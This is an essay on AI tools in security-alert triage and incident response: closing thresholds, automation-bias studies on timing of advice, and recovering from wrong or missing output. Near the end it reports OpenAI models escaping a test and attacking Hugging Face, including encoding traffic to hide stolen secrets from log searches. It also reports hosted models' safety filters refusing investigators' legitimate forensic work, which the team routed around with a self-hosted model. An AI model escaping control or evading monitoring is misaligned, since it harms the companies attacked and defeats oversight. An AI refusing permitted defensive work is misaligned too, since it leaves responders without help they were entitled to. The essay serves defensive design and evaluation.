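The researchers tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four kinds, all from a large company's security operation. Sensitivity stayed at 100% for three kinds and was 80.7% for alerts about suspicious programs. One of the 100% results is based on only five real threats, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 55%.

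REFINE became less accurate when the alerts changed. On alerts about access to stored Windows passwords, its share of correct decisions fell from 91% for the earlier alerts to 54% for the later ones. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that did not appear in the earlier data, such as new security software. REFINE closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% from new ones. It still escalated every threat, so its mistakes gave analysts more work but did not hide any threats from them. A rival method that aimed only for accuracy made the more dangerous mistake of missing threats on the suspicious programs, where its sensitivity fell from 99% to 58%.

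Chen and colleagues rewrite the instructions when accuracy drops or when a sampled check of closed alerts finds a missed threat. The audit arithmetic suggests such a check would seldom find a missed threat in time, so planted attacks would be a better trigger for rewrites. The planted set should include older attacks that still matter, because each rewrite uses only recent alerts and may drop a rule for an attack that has not happened lately. Planted attacks also guard against mistakes learned from analysts, since a tool that copies their decisions will close the same kind of alert they wrongly closed last month.

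### Deciding what to close, pass on and page

The threshold for closing an alert should depend on what a missed event would cost. If a review costs $20 of an analyst's time and would catch the event, closing the alert is cheaper when the chance that it is real times the loss from missing it is below $20. For a staff laptop where a missed intrusion would cost $20,000, the tool may close alerts with less than a 0.1% chance of being real. For a payment database where a missed intrusion would cost $2 million, the limit is 0.001%. About 0.005% of the closed alerts in the worked example were real, which is acceptable for the laptop but not for the database.

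Training can give a tool a badly chosen threshold for closing alerts. Canale trained a small model with rewards that made closing an alert the better choice whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Across six training runs, the trained models closed between 43% and 86% of alerts from unfamiliar attacks, compared with 36% before training. Canale suspects the rewards caused the increase but could not prove it. The trained models also reported 90% confidence in every answer, so a rule based on stated confidence would not have stopped any of these closures.

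Severity limits, like the limits on a tool's other actions, therefore belong in a fixed rule outside the model. In Canale's best system, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close only the rest. Of 127 detected attacks in three simulated runs, the rule sent 102 to analysts, and the model closed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further runs the model wrongly closed four attacks, so the rule limits the damage but does not make the model reliable.

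The tool should escalate an alert when it cannot determine whether the activity is harmless. This includes alerts where a search failed, the evidence conflicts, the program or account is new, or the tool found nothing suspicious but also nothing that explains the activity. It should pass on what it searched for, which searches came back empty or failed, and what information would settle the question. If the tool escalates 2% of the 10,000 alerts for this reason, analysts get 200 more a day, or 50 hours of work. A team that cannot review them all should leave the least risky ones marked as unreviewed, because closing them to keep the queue short would wrongly record them as resolved.

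Night shifts need a stricter limit. If a third of the 109 escalated alerts arrive during an eight-hour night, one analyst on call would face 36 alerts, or nine hours of work, to find about three real events. The tool should wake someone only if waiting until morning would do serious harm and that person can do something about it. For other urgent alerts, it can take a reversible step the team has already approved and leave the review to the day shift. An online shop might set its rules like this.

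| Alert | May the tool close it? | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual access to the payment database | No | Page the security analyst on call, then a named deputy after ten minutes without an answer |
| Suspicious program on a staff laptop | Only with positive evidence that the program is legitimate | Disconnect the laptop and leave the review to the day shift |
| Login from an unusual country | Only if a travel record or a check with the employee explains it | Lock the account, but page the analyst if it has administrator rights |
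| Scan of the public website | Yes, unless a successful login or a changed file follows | Group the alerts and leave them until morning |

The analyst on call needs the access and authority to disconnect the database. Otherwise, the analyst will have to wake someone else to do it.

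## Presenting AI advice to a responder with little time

When an AI tool wakes an analyst with an alert about the payment database, the analyst has a few minutes to decide whether to disconnect the database. The alert's designer decides whether the analyst sees the tool's verdict immediately, sees it after forming an opinion, or sees only the evidence.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Haste could cause either, since copying the tool and ignoring it both save time. The experimental results are mixed, but many researchers expect over-reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, treats it as well established that people in a hurry rely more on tools. It tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether programmers with one hour for a task score higher on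 it than programmers with four.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiments for a designer, because they varied both the time pressure and when people saw the advice. In each puzzle, participants recruited online used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

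A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules. One group got no advice, a second saw the advice with the puzzle, and a third had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. A fourth group got a random mix of these three conditions. On-screen clocks created the time pressure. One recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out, but participants could continue.

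In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with a clock running in every other block. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, the share of flawed recommendations they followed rose only from 51% to 56% when the clock was on, which could be chance. This comparison has a problem, though, because people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it disappeared. If responders do the same, a team that rushes its checks during outages may keep rushing them on quiet days.

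Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, with or without the clocks. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the clocks first, then the figure with them.

| Advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
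| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

The timing of the advice made no significant difference without the clocks. With the clocks, people who saw the advice immediately were 14 seconds faster than people who had to answer first, but they also followed significantly more flawed recommendations. The two groups scored about the same, presumably because copying the advice also gave people right answers quickly.

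Swaroop and colleagues conclude that immediate advice offers the better trade between accuracy and time under pressure. That is right for the study's puzzles about aliens. In 20 minutes, someone who sees the advice first completes about 29 puzzles and someone who answers first about 22, at nearly the same score. The conclusion applies less well to an outage, where one wrong action can do harm that outweighs all the time the advice saved. On these figures, asking for an answer first prevents people from following about six flawed recommendations in every 100 puzzles (15% of the 40 that are flawed). It adds 14 seconds per puzzle, or about four minutes for each mistake prevented. That delay is worthwhile if the mistake would delete customer records, but not if it would restart a healthy server.

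The results also give a rough catch rate. If we count as caught every flawed recommendation that people did not follow, those who saw the advice immediately caught 59% without the clocks and 41% with them. The main example for the approval rule assumed 60%, so it described reviewers who were not in a hurry.

People differed a lot in how often they followed flawed advice, and those who followed it more often in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. When Swaroop and colleagues split participants on this measure, the half who followed it less often did better than both the tool alone and people without it, while the more reliant half generally did not. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised the more reliant half's score from 55% to 70% but did little for the rest. Personality questionnaires could not reliably identify the more reliant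 people in advance. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a team could reserve the slower procedure of answering first for responders who need it, if it has a record of how they handle wrong advice.

The screen showed everything needed to check an alien's prescription, but a responder may have to open three other systems to check a diagnosis. That makes it more tempting to copy the AI's diagnosis, and nobody knows whether 14 seconds would still be enough time to check it.

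### What happened to the pathologists' estimates

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert looked at 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI tool that was accurate on about half the images and well off on the others. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

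The tool reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown.

To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the tool. In another 29, the tool's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the tool was right, so the share of wrong advice that experts accepted must be higher. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the tool, because an expert who estimates 24% one day may estimate 27% a fortnight later. No group judged the images twice without help, so the study can't show how often that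 happens.

These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 judgements each. The errors in them were larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues infer that pressure makes automation bias more severe. They may be right, but individual errors varied by about 20 points either way, and with only 19 cases on each side, a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

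Their better evidence is a measure of reliance that uses nearly all the judgements. It divides the distance an expert moved by that distance plus the distance still separating the expert from the tool:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − tool|)

Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, the tool's estimate is 40%, and the expert's final answer is 30%. The expert moved 10 points toward the tool's estimate and stopped 10 points short of it, so reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the tool and 1 for someone who adopts its answer.

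Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. Experience had an effect of similar size, with each step up through four bands lowering reliance by about 0.06. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the pathology task, reports almost the same rise, from 0.49 to 0.55, but it probably isn't independent confirmation. It covers the same number of judgements with the same average confidence, so it seems to analyse the same experiment.

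The formula ignores the direction in which an answer moves. If the expert in the example had moved away from the tool's answer, from 20% to 10%, the result would be 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like moderate reliance. The formula also counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance, and rushed people are probably less consistent. A team that measures its own responders should collect the first and final answers minutes apart and count movements away from the tool's answer separately.

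### Why pressure sometimes reduces reliance

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) showed people advice after they had given a first answer, and shortened different parts of the decision. Swaroop and colleagues report that cutting the time for the first look had no consistent effect on reliance on the advice, but cutting the time to reconsider usually lowered it.

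Research by the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey offers evidence both that time pressure makes people rely more on automation and that it makes them rely less. In their 2022 paper, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched simulated medical images. A highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, and people searched less of the image when they were rushed and had the aid, which suggests that they relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues cite another study by the pair as evidence that people rely less on automation in time-critical situations. In that study, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Time pressure hurt their performance when the aid's advice came before their own inspection, but not when it came afterwards.

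Considering a second answer takes time, so people in a hurry can save time by keeping the first one they have, whether it came from the tool or from themselves. This would explain most of these results, including why rushed people followed flawed advice more often when Swaroop and colleagues showed it with the puzzle, and why they stuck to their own answers when Cao and colleagues shortened the time to reconsider.

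The quality of people's first answers also affects how readily they switch to a tool's answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they showed the same person. They then saw a tool's answer and had unlimited time to change their own. They switched on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs, because the shorter look left them with weaker first answers. When the tool was wrong, people who had guessed switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who were sure.

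Hua and colleagues expected time pressure to make people accept more of the tool's mistakes, but found no significant increase. The tool made only two mistakes at each speed, so they had little chance of detecting an increase. On the faces the tool got wrong, people's accuracy dropped by about 44% after they saw its answer at the fastest speed and by 31% at the slowest, a difference in the expected direction.

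The tool's users would have scored higher overall by copying all its answers, because it was right on 92.3% of pairs and they were right on only 78.9%. By contrast, in a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices did worse with an aid that was right 85% of the time than without it. Whether relying on a tool is bad for a hurried responder therefore depends on how often the tool is right compared with that responder under the same time pressure.

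### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

Laboratory tasks leave out the caller, the noise and the consequences of a real emergency. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known field trial. At Copenhagen's emergency medical services, a machine-learning model monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* lists the main outcome as the share of confirmed cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. The trial also measured how quickly they did so and how often they guided the caller through resuscitation.

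The alerts did not significantly improve recognition. The tool is several generations old, so the trial is weak evidence of what a current model could detect. It still gives reason not to judge a tool by its accuracy alone, because a patient benefits only if the dispatcher acts on the alert. The form of the alert may have been part of the problem. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave dispatchers no explanation. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could only ask the caller more questions, and any delay could harm the patient.

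In a later Swedish trial, the tool gave its advice after a dispatch nurse had assessed each patient as low priority. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied periods when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances. They randomly assigned patients either to current practice or to a tool that scored their risk of getting worse, and judged the result by where the first free ambulance went. The tool helps to rank patients instead of interrupting a call with a verdict.

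Trials like these are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review from September 2026, found five studies of dispatch support, including one randomised trial. People designing advice for responders still have to rely mostly on laboratory studies.

### Four ways to present the advice, and what each costs

**Asking for the responder's own judgement first** has the best evidence. Under time pressure, it added 14 seconds to a puzzle that otherwise took 41. In an outage, the delay would be far longer if an engineer had to finish a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. The team can ask for much less, such as one line naming the most likely cause, though these experiments didn't test whether a quick guess protects people as well as a considered answer. If the tool needs five minutes to investigate, engineers can form their view while it runs,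 which adds no delay.

The order matters less for a responder who has not formed a view. A newcomer who writes "no idea" and then reads the AI's fluent diagnosis is in the same position as the people who guessed at faces. It would be better to show the newcomer the evidence and call a colleague.

An AI tool can show the responder its evidence, with sources, before any conclusion. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an incident tool built along these lines. The tool must cite a numbered piece of evidence for every factual claim, list the data it failed to retrieve, and write "Unknown" where it has no evidence. A separate check rejects a report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For example, a report on a program that keeps crashing must draw on both the program's state and its logs.

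Six on-call engineers whom the researchers interviewed trusted the tool's diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. The tool named the right cause in all ten faults that the researchers planted, so the test could not show whether its citations would help an engineer notice a wrong diagnosis. Citations should help engineers catch invented facts, but they should help much less with bad reasoning from real facts. For example, when Claude repeatedly misread the graph of a lost cache, a link would have led to a real graph but would not have pointed out the misreading.

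Reading evidence takes longer than reading a conclusion. A responder who spends 20 seconds on each source needs a minute to check three and ten minutes to check 30. A tool that cites 30 sources saves no time, so the team should limit the list to the few that would change the decision.

**Stated uncertainty.** A confidence figure takes a second or two to read, but it can make decisions worse. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of it. In one, showing clinicians the tool's level of certainty improved their diagnoses, except when that level was high, which made them worse. In the other, explaining low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

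A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the answers are correct, and the models that Canale trained to triage alerts gave a confidence of 90% for everything. A team can check this with its replayed incidents, where about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% should be correct. If they are not, it is safer to remove the figure and state in words what is missing. Unlike "78% confident", the statement "The search of the payment provider's logs failed" gives a responder something to do.

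The same review also describes a study in which people agreed with a tool more often when it gave an instruction than when it only described its findings. Responders will therefore be more likely to undo a release if the advice reads "undo the release" than if it reads "errors began two minutes after the release". Instructions suit a tool like TCAS, whose advice is nearly always right but becomes useless after 35 seconds. For most incident tools, a description is safer because it leaves the responder to draw the conclusion.

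One option is to show the responder no recommendation, since a wrong one can make even experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging tutoring, participants who saw no AI suggestion made fewer mistakes on the questions the tool got wrong than participants who saw one. Highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect on over-reliance, so a tool may be able to direct attention without doing the same harm as a recommendation.

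Withholding the recommendation also withholds the right ones. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the responder's accuracy when the tool is right, b the accuracy when it is wrong, and u the accuracy without it. Showing the recommendation improves accuracy if

pa + (1 − p)b > u, or p > (u − b) / (a − b).

Suppose the very experienced radiologists would be right 75% of the time on their own, an invented figure. The suggestion then helps only if the tool is right more than (75 − 45.5) / (82.3 − 45.5), or about 80%, of the time. If haste lowered their unaided accuracy to 65% and changed nothing else, that threshold would fall to about 53%.

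Time pressure therefore makes advice both more valuable and more dangerous. In the alien experiment, rushed people followed flawed advice more often. But rushed people who got no advice scored 0.51, compared with 0.74 for those who saw it immediately, and they were no faster. Hiding the recommendation makes sense when the tool is no better than the hurried responder, or when its typical mistakes do much more harm than a person's. The formula counts all mistakes equally, so the team has to judge the difference in harm separately.

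| Presentation | Added time | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | 14 seconds on a short puzzle, or nothing while the tool is still running | Diagnosis by someone who knows the system |
| Evidence with sources first | About a minute for three sources | Actions that are hard to undo |
| Stated uncertainty | A few seconds | Tools whose stated confidence matches their record |
| No recommendation | The time to reach a conclusion unaided, perhaps many minutes in an outage | Tools that do no better than the responder |

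Only the 14 seconds comes from an experiment. The other times are estimates that a team should replace with its own.

A tool can combine these choices. The night-time message about the payment database might state that an administrator's account has copied 40,000 customer records to a new address, that no scheduled job explains it, and that the search of the travel records failed. It would link to the log of the copying and offer two buttons, one to disconnect the database and one to keep watching. The tool would show its own verdict after the analyst chose but before the command ran. Reading the verdict would take a few seconds, and if it differed from the analyst's choice, the analyst would have a reason to spend another minute on the log.

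### What US and EU rules ask for

US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. In 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration said the exemption does not cover software for time-critical decisions. It reasoned that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so a team building a clinical tool should work from the revised text.

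Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include tools that prioritise emergency calls but not an ordinary online shop's outage assistant. Suppliers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or stop the system. The article specifically mentions systems that make recommendations, but it does not address time pressure or prescribe when or how advice should appear.

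Knowing that a tool can be wrong may do little to stop people from following its mistakes. Hua and colleagues truthfully told participants that the tool would be right on 92.3% of the faces, but participants still gave up correct answers for its wrong ones. Showing the advice a little later, with two or three sources, might give a responder more time to check it, which an on-screen warning does not do.

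## Noticing and recovering from wrong or missing output

However a team presents a tool's advice, responders will sometimes act on wrong output, and a tool will sometimes produce nothing when it should. Teams need to watch for five failures: people follow a wrong diagnosis, they assume all is well because the tool reports nothing, automation hides a growing fault, an automatic action starts a second incident, or the tool refuses a request or is down.

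### A wrong diagnosis that people follow

A wrong diagnosis gets harder to abandon the longer a team works from it. Engineers choose which graphs to open based on their current explanation, so they mostly see evidence that bears on it. Their mitigations also change the system, which makes the evidence for other explanations harder to interpret. When Claude mistook a lost cache for rising demand, it recommended more servers. These would probably have eased the load a little, which a team could have taken as confirmation. The problem grows when several agents work in sequence. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that an early error can spread and become hard to trace because one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

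The most useful sign of a wrong diagnosis is a failed prediction. Before acting on a diagnosis, a responder can write down what else should be true if it is right, and what should change after the mitigation. For instance, if demand has doubled, the number of separate customers should also be much higher, whereas in a lost-cache outage it would be about the same as before. A diagnosis is also more doubtful if the team keeps adding exceptions to save it.

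Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well doctors notice dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The mock ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses presented as an AI system's recommendation and could revise the choice. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two that gave dangerously too much or too little of a treatment.

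Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%), referred another seven to a senior doctor and let six through. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it counts the referrals as stopped, on the assumption that the senior would reject the advice. Senior doctors in the study stopped 83% themselves, so if the seniors consulted did no better, the combined rate would be about 90%.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This matters more for a real tool, which should give unsafe advice much less often than one time in three. If 50 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, the doctors would stop about 42 of those and 276 of the safe ones. Not all of the 276 would be mistakes, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. But doctors may stop intervening if most of the advice they overrule is sound.

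Asking a colleague helped most. Doctors wanted a second opinion on 40% of patients before they saw the AI's advice and on 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Those with less than five years in intensive care asked more often than the others (70% compared with 28%). With a colleague to call, these junior doctors were about as safe as their seniors, stopping or referring 94% of the unsafe recommendations compared with 91%.

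The tool's explanations seem to have helped little. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations on it or go back more often to the chart or the monitor. They apparently noticed that a dose looked wrong and felt no need to find out why. Noticing that a dose looks wrong is enough to reject it, but an engineer who rejects a diagnosis still has to find the right one.

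A colleague can also make things worse. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

Hurried responders would probably catch less than the doctors' 83%. The doctors had no time limit, they gave their own answer first, and the unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the rate. In the experiment with alien patients, rushed participants who saw the advice immediately caught only 41% of the flawed recommendations.

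An incident team can use the doctors' best safeguard by deciding in advance when to apply it. For example, if payments have not recovered ten minutes after a mitigation, the responder calls a colleague and gives them the evidence without the tool's conclusion.

### Silence taken for safety

A quiet tool is evidence of safety only if it would have raised an alert had something been wrong. Suppose an engineer has noticed some odd logins and thinks there is a 20% chance of an intruder. The security tool detects 80% of such intrusions and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If it has raised no alert, the chance of an intruder falls to

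(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%.

If the tool has lost its connection to the login records, it reports nothing whether or not there is an intruder, so the chance of an intruder is still 20%. The engineer sees the same empty screen as when a working tool finds nothing.

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. One finding is that when an automatic safeguard misses a problem, it can delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis. A crew that expects a warning for a certain fault may rule that fault out because the warning never came.

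In July 2026, security systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected part of an intrusion. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, and the intruder spent about two and a half days inside the company's network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Most of the group's roughly 17,600 actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The defenders therefore had to find the few that worked among thousands of weak signals spread over several systems, according to Hugging Face's technical report, which Constellation Research quotes in *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

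Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI triage tool with surfacing the attack by connecting signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later technical report says that several monitoring systems had produced signals, but the alerts were given too low a priority, so nobody had the whole picture while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the tool found the intrusion too late to stop the theft of credentials. The attacker was busiest on a Saturday, when it carried out 44% of its actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend coverage had been weak.

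Responders can make the same mistake during the investigation if they assume that a search has found everything. noze reports that a plain search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the passwords, access keys and other secrets the attacker had collected, because the attacker had encoded its traffic. The team found the rest once it could decode the traffic. If the company had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the attacker could have kept using the others, but the company had already begun to replace secrets more widely as a precaution.

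A lack of activity can show that a tool has stopped working. A night without alerts almost certainly means a fault if the tool normally raises 40 a night, but means very little if it normally raises two, because chance alone would produce an empty night about once a week. A team whose tool raises few alerts should send a harmless test event through the whole path, from the monitored system to the responder's phone, about every ten minutes, and sound an alarm if it fails to arrive. This simpler test only checks whether the tool is working, whereas the planted attacks used to test triage measure how much it misses.

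During an incident, customer complaints deserve the same weight as an alert, especially when the tool has raised none.

### Automation that hides a growing fault

Automation that keeps a service healthy also removes the symptoms that would have alerted someone to a fault. Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes decompensation, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. At first the automation works harder and harder to offset the disturbance, and everything looks normal. Then it reaches its limit, and the system fails suddenly.

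Reed gives the example of an autopilot that holds a plane straight despite a faulty rudder. It applies more and more correction until it reaches the limit its designers set, then disconnects, and the plane swings violently to one side. The pilots go from a routine flight to an emergency with almost no warning. He sees the same risk in automation that adds servers when load rises. This automation can also overload a service that all the new servers depend on.

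Suppose a fault at the online shop steadily increases the computing work each payment takes. The shop normally needs 10 servers, the fault raises that by 2 every hour, and the automation may run at most 20.

| Hours since the fault began | Servers needed | Servers running | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | Nothing |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | Nothing |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | Nothing |
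| 6 | 22 | 20 | Slow and failed payments |

An alert on payment times would arrive after the fifth hour, when the team has no spare capacity left. An alert on the number of servers could arrive at the second hour, three hours before capacity runs out. The time left is the unused capacity divided by the rate at which the fault uses it up, here (20 − 14) / 2 = 3 hours. If the team needs 90 minutes to find and repair such a fault, it should get the alert with at least two hours left, which here means by the time 16 servers are in use. A fault that speeds up will leave less time than the formula gives, so a wider margin is wise.

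Responders should therefore look for rising effort with unchanged results, such as more restarts, more retries or a longer queue. This can be harder to spot with AI agents than with simple automation. If a script only restarts a server, responders can track the number of restarts. But an agent may restart the server at two o'clock, clear a cache at three and move traffic at four, and none of those counts looks unusual. A team should count all of an agent's interventions on a service together. It should also page someone when the tool reaches a limit on its actions, such as the shop's three restarts an hour, because the fault may soon be more than the tool can handle.

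Taking over from the automation is risky. In the aviation incidents that Woods discusses, crews who had trouble changing the automation's settings often took over late and abruptly. If the shop's engineers switched off the automation at hour five and went back to ten servers, they would cause the outage it had been preventing. They should freeze the number of servers at 20 and reduce the load, for example by turning off product recommendations, while they look for the cause. In firefighting, a commander who asks for more crews only when the need is certain gets them too late, so good commanders keep some in reserve.

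### An automatic action that causes a second incident

Shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, a fault in ordinary automation took down a widely used database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into the addresses of its servers.

One program at AWS writes plans for this directory, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan to the database's entry, and the delayed copy then overwrote it with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database and left the directory in a state where no copy could apply another plan. Each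 step made sense given the information the program had, but together they produced an empty entry that only people could repair. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m.

The database was back in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than 14, because other automation reacted badly to the failure and to the recovery.

| What the automation did | What engineers did |
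|---|---|
| The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish control over a huge number of them after 2:25. Its attempts timed out before it could finish, and it queued more. | With no written procedure for this, they tried several fixes. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines. By 5:28 the system had control of all the servers. |
| The system that sends network settings to new servers built up a backlog. | They reduced its load, and delays were back to normal by 10:36. |
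| Health checks failed on equipment that was healthy but whose settings had not arrived. Automatic failover, which moves traffic away from faulty equipment, took working capacity out of service. | Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 they switched failover off, which ended the connection errors. |

Equipment that kept going in and out of service was the clearest sign of the failover problem, because broken equipment usually stays broken. AWS does not explain why nearly three hours passed before anyone switched failover off. Switching off a safeguard during an outage is an uncomfortable decision, but a team can make it faster if it has agreed beforehand who may do it and what to check first.

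Code that an AI tool writes during an incident can also cause a second incident, as it did in Reed's code-translation case. The service had two live versions, an older one in Java and a newer one in Go, a language the responders did not know. The Go version did not handle one rare case, which left some data without the right labels, so the responders asked the tool to translate the missing piece from the Java version. The engineer who wrote the Go version had left, the service went through two or three releases, and the clean-up took days, although Reed would have expected AI to do well on such a small, well-defined job.

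The story came from Reed's network of incident specialists, so outsiders cannot check it or his guess that the incident lasted two to three times as long as it otherwise would have. The mechanism is still believable. The team could not read the repair, so it could find mistakes only by running the code on real data. Reed thinks the incident commander would have looked for someone who knew Go if anyone had mentioned that AI was writing the code. If the Java version could still have handled the affected requests, sending them there would have been safer than writing new code.

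If a previously healthy part of the system develops a new symptom soon after an automatic action, responders should suspect the action. Etsy's engineers looked first for the latest software change, so a tool's actions belong in the same record as software changes. Undoing the action may not be enough, because removing faulty code doesn't reverse what the code did to the data. The team should therefore save a copy of that data before running any repair it cannot fully check.

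### A tool that refuses or is unavailable

AI tools sometimes refuse incident work in real emergencies as well as in benchmarks, as Hugging Face found in July. To reconstruct an attack, its team had to give a language model large numbers of the attacker's commands and programs. The team first tried leading models hosted by their suppliers (Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze), but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters screen the material, which looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it.

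Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines, so the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in it stayed inside the company. The team analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and Hugging Face estimates that the work would usually have taken days. The time saved is an estimate, but the company's report that the hosted models blocked the work is first-hand.

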